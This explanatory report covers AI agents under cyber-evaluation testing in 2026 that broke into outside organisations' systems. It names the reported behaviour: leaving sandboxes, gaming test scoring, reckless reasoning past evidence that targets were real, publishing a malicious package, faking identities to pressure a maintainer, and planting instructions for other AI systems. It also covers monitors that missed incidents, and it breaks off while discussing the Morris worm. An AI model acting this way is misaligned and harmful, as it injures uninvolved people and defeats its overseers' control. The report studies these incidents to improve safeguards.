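# When AI agents harm outsiders during testing: precedents from software and security research

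## What a test may touch, and how outsiders come to be harmed

AI agents broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations during tests in 2026, according to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (PBS News, 2026). An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The affected organisations had neither run the tests nor agreed to take part in them.

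Accidents of this kind happened long before AI agents existed. Programmers have lost control of self-copying programs, engineers have stopped machinery by scanning the network it was on, and researchers' experiments have disrupted internet traffic or disturbed strangers. Knowing how testers normally keep a test within bounds helps explain what went wrong in these cases.

### The limits of a security test

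The clearest model is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for US federal agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The planning phase sets most of the limits on the test.

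Suppose a retailer hires a security firm to find out whether an outsider could reach its customer records. The two sides agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints settled before the test starts. In practice, these rules cover what the testers may do, to which targets and at what times, and when they must stop.

The scope is the set of systems and people that the testers have permission to act on. For the retailer, it would be a list of internet addresses and a list of exclusions. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of excluding a payroll database because the company cannot risk losing it. They also advise testers to check beforehand that every public address on the list belongs to the client, since one wrong digit can direct the attack at somebody else.

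Authorisation is permission to access a system from someone entitled to give it, and much of the trouble is over who is entitled. The retailer's managers can authorise tests on the retailer's own servers, but if part of the online shop runs on another company's network, or on a machine that several businesses share, the other owner usually has to consent in writing as well.

Isolation is the technical separation of a test environment from everything outside it. Engineers call an isolated environment a sandbox. The retailer could let the testers attack a copy of its shop, filled with invented customers, on a network with no outside connection. Scarfone and colleagues suggest using a copy when a technique is likely to crash a system or expose personal records. But a copy usually differs from the production system, the one in real use, so testers who attack only the copy can miss weaknesses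 in the original. Penetration testers therefore often launch real attacks on production systems, without isolation, and rely on scope and authorisation to keep outsiders safe.

A stop mechanism halts a test even when the thing being tested misbehaves. The retailer and the security firm would agree on when to halt, whom to call, and who may let the work resume. If something breaks, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the testers stop until the client has dealt with it, though in many cases they need only leave the affected systems alone. These arrangements depend on the testers being people who answer the phone. Testers can't call off a program that copies itself from machine to machine by phoning it, so they need a way to halt it from outside, such as cutting its network connection.

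Scope and authorisation define what testers are allowed to do, but it takes isolation and a stop mechanism to restrict what the test actually does. A list of permitted addresses, for example, does not block traffic to other addresses. A penetration test can also harm the client despite these limits. Scarfone and colleagues warn that even experienced testers cannot completely remove the risk of damage.

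### How testers measure an AI agent's hacking ability

AI developers test whether their models can break into computers so they can design safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how these tests work.

The usual test format comes from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a target built for the purpose, and contestants prove success by retrieving it. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) treats these contests as a controlled but fairly realistic stand-in for practical security work.

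An evaluation of an agent follows the same pattern. Testers set up a small network, give the agent a machine on it with a command line and other tools, and write a prompt with a fictional scenario. The agent might play an employee of an invented company who has to get into another machine on the company's network and bring back the flag. The testers don't tell the agent how to do it. The agent issues a command, reads the output, picks the next command, and repeats this until it has the flag, gives up or reaches a limit on time or cost. The British government's AI Security Institute has built Inspect Cyber, software for setting up such evaluations with different combinations of agents, sandboxes and scoring methods.

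A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Testers do many runs, partly because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When Anthropic searched in July 2026 for evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet, it had 141,006 to review. Runs can also be long. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the seven that ended in break-ins each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. People cannot follow every run as it happens at that volume, and Anthropic listed real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

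Testers can easily check whether an agent found the flag, but the result is crude because an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* makes this objection. *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, addresses it by splitting each task into subtasks that testers can score separately. In 2024 the best agents, working without the subtasks to guide them, could finish only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. Anthropic began its own cyber evaluations with *Cybench* in February 2025 and has since added tests in which models look for previously unknown vulnerabilities.

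As the agents improved, the targets had to become harder and more realistic. The AI Security Institute now also runs simulations of multi-step attacks, as described in its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that public capture-the-flag tasks no longer sufficed because they were too simple, too unlike real networks, and poor at representing how defenders watch for intruders. The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a variety of operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software.

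But if testers routinely build convincing fakes, looking real is no longer good evidence that a target is real. Anthropic made this point in July about its own models' mistakes. It only partly excuses those mistakes, because Anthropic later concluded that the models had also been biased in how they interpreted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet.

Testers also tend to run these evaluations with safeguards off. Commercial models usually come with monitoring and with classifiers, which are programs that screen for signs of misuse. These safeguards could block the attack and prevent testers from measuring the model's own ability. Anthropic calls it standard to run cyber evaluations without them. The model still has its safety training when they are off. For some tests, developers go further and use a "helpful-only" version that lacks this training too, but Anthropic did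 not do so in the runs that led to the July disclosures. Anthropic says that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Unlike the retailer's penetration test, this arrangement relies almost entirely on isolation. In the cases Anthropic examined, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. A misconfiguration had in fact left the internet accessible, and neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the environments knew it. With no written scope and no classifiers, the model's own judgement was almost the only protection left for strangers' computers.

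### Four routes from a test to an outsider

Sometimes a test leaves its scope, as happened in the AI break-ins of 2026. Scarfone and colleagues also caution that a tester actively scanning a building for Bluetooth devices is likely to reach people's personal devices as well as the company's. The remedies are to define the scope precisely, check who owns each target, and isolate the test whenever it doesn't need the real system.

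Those remedies don't help when a test stays within its agreed targets but has effects that nobody foresaw. CPNI's *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems* (2011), a guide from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, covers the computers that run industrial plant and other physical processes. Testers commonly begin with a scan, in which a program sends rapid requests to a machine, often with invalid data, to find out what is running there. On this kind of equipment, the scan alone can make a process or a whole machine fail, and further probing may alter data or cause physical damage. This can harm people who depend on the plant but, unlike its owner, never agreed to the test.

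CPNI therefore advises testers to work on a backup or offline system whenever possible. At an owner's site, they should not exploit a weakness they find unless they can do so on isolated or offline components, because public health and safety may be at stake. On a production system, they need permission for each step as they reach it, from people on call throughout the test.

A tester can get permission from two businesses that share a machine, but not from everyone who uses a public system such as a road, the routing system that directs internet traffic, or a package registry (a public store of ready-made software components). A test that publishes a package to a registry may affect anyone who installs it. The operator of a shared system can permit an experiment on its own equipment, but its permission is a poor substitute for the consent of all the users.

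Other tests target people who have not agreed to be tested. In social engineering, a tester tries to trick someone into giving away information or access. CPNI describes testers who phone employees, pose as someone in authority and talk them into revealing something useful for a break-in. The employer has agreed to this, but the testers cannot warn the employees without spoiling the result. Scarfone and colleagues note that such a test can embarrass the people it targets, and they want the findings to improve security without singling anyone out.

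Consent is even harder to settle when a researcher tests strangers, because no employer can consent on their behalf. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that an agent under test in July 2026 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. That incident also fits two of the other descriptions, because the agent had left its simulated network and was acting on a public platform.

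Tests harm outsiders in four main ways: outages, data exposure, lost time and injury. In an outage, a system stops working for the people who depend on it. In a data exposure, someone gets access to records they have no right to see, which is a harm even if nobody misuses them. Lost time is easy to overlook. It includes the hours administrators spend tracing strange traffic and cleaning up machines, and the time other people spend answering messages generated by a test. Injury is possible when the system being tested moves or controls something that moves.

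### Choosing the cases

An accident counts as a precedent here if it meets three conditions. First, it happened during a test or experiment, which rules out ordinary crime and faults in products already in normal use. Second, it harmed outsiders or came close to doing so. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes a near miss from October 2026, in which agents in another firm's evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff but reached no private data. Third, a primary record of it exists, such as a report by the people who ran the test or were harmed by it, a court judgment, an official investigation or a published paper.

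Accidents that meet these conditions can show how a test comes to harm outsiders and which limit was missing. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because an accident is recorded only if somebody notices it and writes it down. In October 2026 India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, said that AI models under test had read confidential records in Indian organisations' live systems. According to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026), none of the organisations had detected the intrusion, and in every case the AI company told them about it.

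Companies that search for such incidents can still miss some. Anthropic's search in July found three. A fourth, from January, emerged only in August, in transcripts the search had passed over. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to the general risk, because four of the six were attempts at the same task against the same real company, and a single partner had built every environment involved. A firm needs transcripts of its runs to calculate even this rate.

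The older record is probably skewed in a similar way. It over-represents accidents large enough to interest a court or an investigator, and those that researchers were willing to report about their own work. People probably seldom recorded a scan that froze an office printer and wasted somebody's afternoon.

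## What AI agents did to outsiders during tests in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are better documented than most test accidents because the testers had transcripts of what their agents did. But most published accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests, and Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents within about six weeks.

The failures differed from case to case. In tests built by the firm Irregular, a misconfiguration gave agents internet access they should not have had. The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access but didn't anticipate how they would use it. OpenAI's agents got out of the environment meant to isolate them.

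### Internet access left open by mistake

AI developers use Irregular to build and help run their cyber evaluations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic has published the most detail, on three incidents in July and a fourth in September. In all four, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access.

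The most serious damage that Anthropic found in July came from its model Claude Opus 4.7. The model's task was to break into an invented company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. The model downloaded users' email addresses from the business's site, collected chat histories and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the site no longer responded.

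In three other runs of the same task, Opus 4.7 ended up at the same business. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the reasoning it wrote between actions, it said at some point in every run that the system was real, but it carried on each time. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

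Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, harmed outsiders it was not targeting. Its task was to hack a fictional company. In the simulated network, it found setup instructions that required the company's developers to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it.

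To publish anything, the agent needed an account, which required an email address. It tried to get a phone number to register an email address and looked for money to pay for the number, but failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The agent took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the package and publishing it.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database.

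Early in the run, the model had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It later concluded that the registry was probably simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. It never properly reconsidered that conclusion, and when security scanners installed the package, the model treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise. The session timed out while it was preparing another package.

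Anthropic was also testing an unreleased research model when the test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for the missing machine and reached the open internet. It reasoned and experimented at length to determine whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 systems, assumed that the live ones near its old target were other contestants' targets, and tried to get into several. It broke into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. None of the other six Anthropic runs that ended in break-ins stopped for this reason.

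In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally assigned its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and issued the command to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, without success.

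In between, the model found a machine belonging to an outsider, used a password stored on it to take administrator control, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only about 1% of its reasoning passages, and never questioned in them whether it had authorisation. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance.

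On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a case similar to the Opus 4.7 one. Its model had also been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and the fictional target's name also matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data. OpenAI said that the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation, but did not report whether the model had seen signs that the site was real or what ended the attack.

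The two developers may be describing the same website, though neither named it. Opus 4.7 found accounts on its victim's system with email addresses such as ctf@example.com, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them there.

In early August, Meta confirmed that Irregular had also been involved in an incident with one of Meta's models (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular told Martin that all three companies had "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

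Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* repeated this, traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, and said the firm had resolved it before Anthropic's first report. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three July incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. Irregular may be using "scenario" to mean the environment behind them, in which one wrong setting could expose several tasks at once. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms and said either could have caught it by checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began.

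### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI wanted to measure what agents could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so it let them use the open internet, partly to download tools. It had switched off the developers' classifiers, as is usual, and had isolated the agents from its other systems.

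According to OpenAI, the prompt told these agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. It listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. It did not explain how they could use the internet, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.

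Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly during one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then invented identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged its proposed change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

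The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside network services. It also put a server containing attack code on the public internet, although OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

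A human maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. It warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant. The finding of no harm does not account for the time people lost dealing with the agent.

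AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls it uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that these people were real, and AISI describes its evidence so far as mixed. The edits that made the agent's activity look harmless don't show that it did, since an agent could do the same to fool a simulated maintainer. AISI's security staff, rather than the agent, ended the episode. They noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and terminated every run within about an hour.

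### Agents that left an isolated environment

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began during ExploitGym, an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The prompts asked models to carry out advanced attacks by complex routes. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they escaped it and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

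The models knowingly attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. During the attack, they used stolen credentials and took test solutions from its production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into four accounts on four other public services. They had used two of the accounts in the operation and had only read the contents of the other two.

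Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes coordinated through an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

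Within four hours, the agents had a general way to cheat the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI had written in July that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and the investigators' account fits this if "solving" means getting the score. Breaking into a company's database is still an intrusion when an agent does it to improve its test result rather than to hurt the company.

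Agents under test at OpenAI took over another outsider's site for a similar purpose. According to Fortune (2026), they turned a German wiki into a message board where they shared tips on cheating in their evaluations. The wiki's owners had not authorised this, in the sense set out earlier, but it is easy to mistake permission to edit a public page for permission to use it for any purpose.

### How the incidents came to light

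OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to the discovery of several other incidents. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified its three July incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about the incident with OpenAI's model, and Meta's confirmation followed.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When it became public |
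|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, Irregular test (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| Three other Anthropic incidents, Irregular tests (Anthropic) | April onwards | Anthropic, by 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model, Irregular test (OpenAI) | No date given | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| AISI's cyber ranges (AISI) | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July | 4 August |
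| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 7–13 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Week before 21 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |

Most of these testers published within about a week of learning what had happened, and the long delays came before anyone knew. The January break-in took about eight months to become public, and the person whose information the model had read could do nothing about it meanwhile. Anthropic found that break-in partly by luck, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two it had reached had not detected the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face did detect its intrusion, but a company that runs a large technical platform is better placed than most to notice an intruder.

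The German wiki case led to a dispute about disclosure. OpenAI called the case misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for when to report such incidents. But Fortune noted that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the takeover. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI was slow to discover the takeover or to report it.

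### Why the two incident rates are not comparable

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%. Taken at face value, AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high.

Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts. AISI's total includes GPT-5.6 Sol's run because the model registered outside accounts and exposed a server, which nobody contacted. AISI's total would probably be much smaller by Anthropic's standard, because the most serious attempts failed.

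The two totals also cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic's includes every cyber evaluation run in which it thought the model could have obtained internet access, including any in which the model solved its task without looking beyond the test network. AISI's comes from one difficult exercise in which every agent had internet access and some had reason to think the task was impossible within its scope. In Anthropic's incidents too, the models turned to the internet after failing to reach or solve their intended target or, in Mythos 5's case, after choosing a plan that depended on a public registry. A rate that counted only runs in which an agent had both an open connection and a task it couldn't finish would be more useful, but neither organisation has published one.

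AISI's 8% also combines models with very different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The nine runs weren't fully independent, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub.

Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and had an automated auditor try to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce. They still suggest that the figure of one in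 23,500 is little help in predicting what Mythos 5 would do when it can't solve a task within scope.

Outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate for Irregular's tests as a whole. The firm declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected clients beyond the three already known. When Irregular later published its findings, The Record objected that they added nothing to the earlier disclosures and omitted the total number of incidents. Irregular said it had waited for its customers to comment first. That explains the timing of its post, but Irregular could have given a total without naming anyone.

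### Whether the setup or the models were at fault

The organisations involved at first mainly emphasised the test setup. In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task). Its models had been told that there was no internet, which Anthropic said arguably gave them reasonable grounds to mistake real systems for simulated ones. OpenAI blamed test configurations and controls, combined with its models' growing capabilities. Irregular stressed that its cases involved neither an escape from a sandbox nor "a sophisticated cyber action".

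By setting a capture-the-flag exercise, the testers had told the agents to attack, and they had also given the agents false information about where they were. If a client gave a penetration tester the wrong list of addresses, most people would blame the client for what followed.

They would expect the tester to stop on seeing a stranger's customer records, but Opus 4.7 wrote that it was looking at real users' data and continued in all four runs. Martin observed that Irregular's description conflicted with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" Mythos 5 went to to publish its package. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, applied his term "genie behavior" to the AISI case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented the case as part of a growing problem of control.

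The original defence is especially weak in the AISI case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the Irregular incidents because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so false information about the connection can't explain what the model did. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

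In September, Anthropic abandoned much of its July interpretation. It now considers the behaviour misaligned for showing biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task when this could cause harm. It also regrets using what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

The new interpretation is based largely on experiments with the original transcripts. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from its tools, without the surrounding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly stated that the system was real in response to about 1% of them. The model could therefore recognise the evidence,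 but seldom did so once it was carrying out a plan.

Anthropic also rewound the transcript to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the harmful package, changed the evidence available to it, and let it continue. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the model was simply misinformed, because correcting its information changed what it wrote much more than what it did.

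In replays where Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

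Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on what it was told about authorisation. When Anthropic asked it partway through the attack whether it had permission, its answer was yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, it acknowledged every time that it had none. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model just read public pages or users' data. A note from the test's operator prohibiting access cut the figure to zero.

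This result gives some support to the setup explanation. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company as real but wrongly inferred, without checking, that it had agreed to take part. A sentence from the operator would have corrected this mistake.

The research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck. In July Anthropic had taken its restraint as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from the moment the model recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It quit far more readily when offered a command to end a broken task without penalty, which it always used within four turns of losing its target.

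These replays begin in the middle of an attack, so a model may continue partly because its history already contains harmful steps. Anthropic relied on AI models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 doubted its own claim to be in a simulation.

Comparing different models on the same transcript avoids some of these problems, because they all start from the same history. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, held back every time. The setup was identical, so the difference must come from the models. Five of the seven models in AISI's ranges took no unsanctioned actions, which also suggests that the behavior depends on the model.

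Anthropic traces part of the difference to a decision it made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made its task impossible. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and Anthropic's employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version and is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. It has not found a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

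The setup therefore explains how the agents reached strangers' computers, and Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But the setup doesn't explain why some models continued where others stopped. That difference matters for tests like AISI's, which need some internet access to be realistic, so testers can't count on isolation to contain a reckless model. It also matters for monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

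Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic's models still comes from Anthropic. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check Anthropic's conclusions about that run, but it has withheld the Opus 4.7 transcripts to protect the company that the model attacked.

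## Self-copying programs that got out of control: Xerox and the Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Unlike a virus, it doesn't need to attach itself to another program. Researchers at Xerox built worms to do useful work on idle office computers, and lost control of one overnight. In November 1988, a student released a worm that slowed or stopped computers across the United States. Both programs had a built-in limit on their number of copies, and both limits failed. The Xerox researchers could still halt their worm, but the student could not halt his.

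### How the Xerox worms worked

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto had room for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. At night, many of the machines ran only a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to treat them as one large computer.

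The Xerox worms consisted of segments, each a copy of the program running on a different machine. In the simplest version, every segment stored the worm's intended size. To find another machine, a segment counted up from its own machine's network number, sending each machine a short query about whether it was free. A machine running the memory test replied that it was. The segment then asked that machine to restart and load a new program, which the segment supplied over the network. Nobody could force an Alto to restart from the network, so the machine had to accept the request.

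Segments regularly sent status reports to one another. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. A user could therefore reclaim a machine by restarting it, and the worm would move elsewhere. This reporting scaled poorly because each update took n × (n − 1) messages for n segments, which is 6 for three segments but 9,900 for 100. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of one machine.

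### The overnight failure and the stop packet

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight to test this replacement mechanism. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon loaded its program there again and crashed the machine.

Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that the code for starting a new segment no longer worked. They never confirmed this, but it fits what they saw. A new segment was normally a copy of the program already running, so one damaged segment could pass the fault to every machine it tried to use. Each of those machines crashed before it could join the worm, which left the worm below its intended size and still searching for more. The size limit made the accident worse because it counted running segments, not the machines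 the worm had tried. A worm meant for a few computers could therefore crash machines throughout the building.

Nobody could tell which machines still held live segments, and some were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about such an accident and had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send out a packet, a small unit of network data, that stopped every running worm. About 100 crashed machines remained, and the packet couldn't revive them because a crashed Alto had no program running that could respond to the network. Someone had to restart each machine in person.

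An earlier experiment on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, used a different way to stop a program. A program called Creeper moved from machine to machine, and a later version sometimes copied itself. A second program, Reaper, travelled the same network looking for copies of Creeper to log out. Reaper had to find each copy, whereas the Xerox packet reached all the running segments without anyone knowing where they were.

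Shoch and Hupp's colleagues lost time to the dead machines, but apparently none of their files. The worm programs contained no disk driver, the software that lets a program read from or write to a disk. Users sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle machine, and Shoch and Hupp considered writing on one "a profoundly antisocial act". They never identified a case in which a worm had tried to do so. Leaving out the driver protected the disks better than an instruction not to touch them would have, since a corrupted program may not follow its instructions.

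Shoch and Hupp then looked for other ways a worm could grow too large. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network cable, and someone disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each. A connection that works in only one direction can cause a similar problem, because one segment detects a complete worm while another detects a missing segment.

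To prevent this, they made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. They designed each segment to shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving reports, on the assumption that it was the source of the problem. They also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", to monitor the local network. The watcher could automatically shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond set limits, and it kept a log for working out afterwards what had gone wrong.

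After the initial test period, the worms ran without failure until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. It is impossible to say how much the watcher contributed, because Shoch and Hupp had also improved the worms. The two researchers also became more careful with shared equipment. One later worm loaded a network test onto as many as 120 machines. Restarting them all at once after the test could have overwhelmed the server that supplied their usual program, so each machine first waited for a roughly random time.

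### What Morris was trying to do

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988, when the internet linked about 60,000 computers, most of them used for research. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal judgment that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate by exploiting flaws he had found. He released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its connection with Cornell.

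Morris's motive was unclear at the time. He refused to be interviewed by a Cornell commission, which speculated that he might have had no explicit purpose, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1989), published before the appeal ruling, Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford found it puzzling that people defended the worm as a harmless experiment when Morris had not explained himself. The worm contained no commands to destroy data, but it hid itself and had no mechanism to halt its spread. Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had meant it to stay small.

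This is compatible with the court's account, since a worm would have to spread widely to demonstrate weak security across the internet. The worm therefore counts as an experiment here, though an unauthorised and secret one.

Morris tested part of the program. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), a study by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, reports that Cornell's mail logs showed tests of one of its break-in methods from 19 October. But the logs concern how the worm would get into a computer, not how fast copies would build up there.

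### The rule that defeated the limit

Morris wanted the worm to use little processing time and escape notice. Several copies would slow a computer down and draw attention, so he had the worm check each computer for an existing copy. If it found one, it was supposed to leave the computer alone instead of copying itself there.

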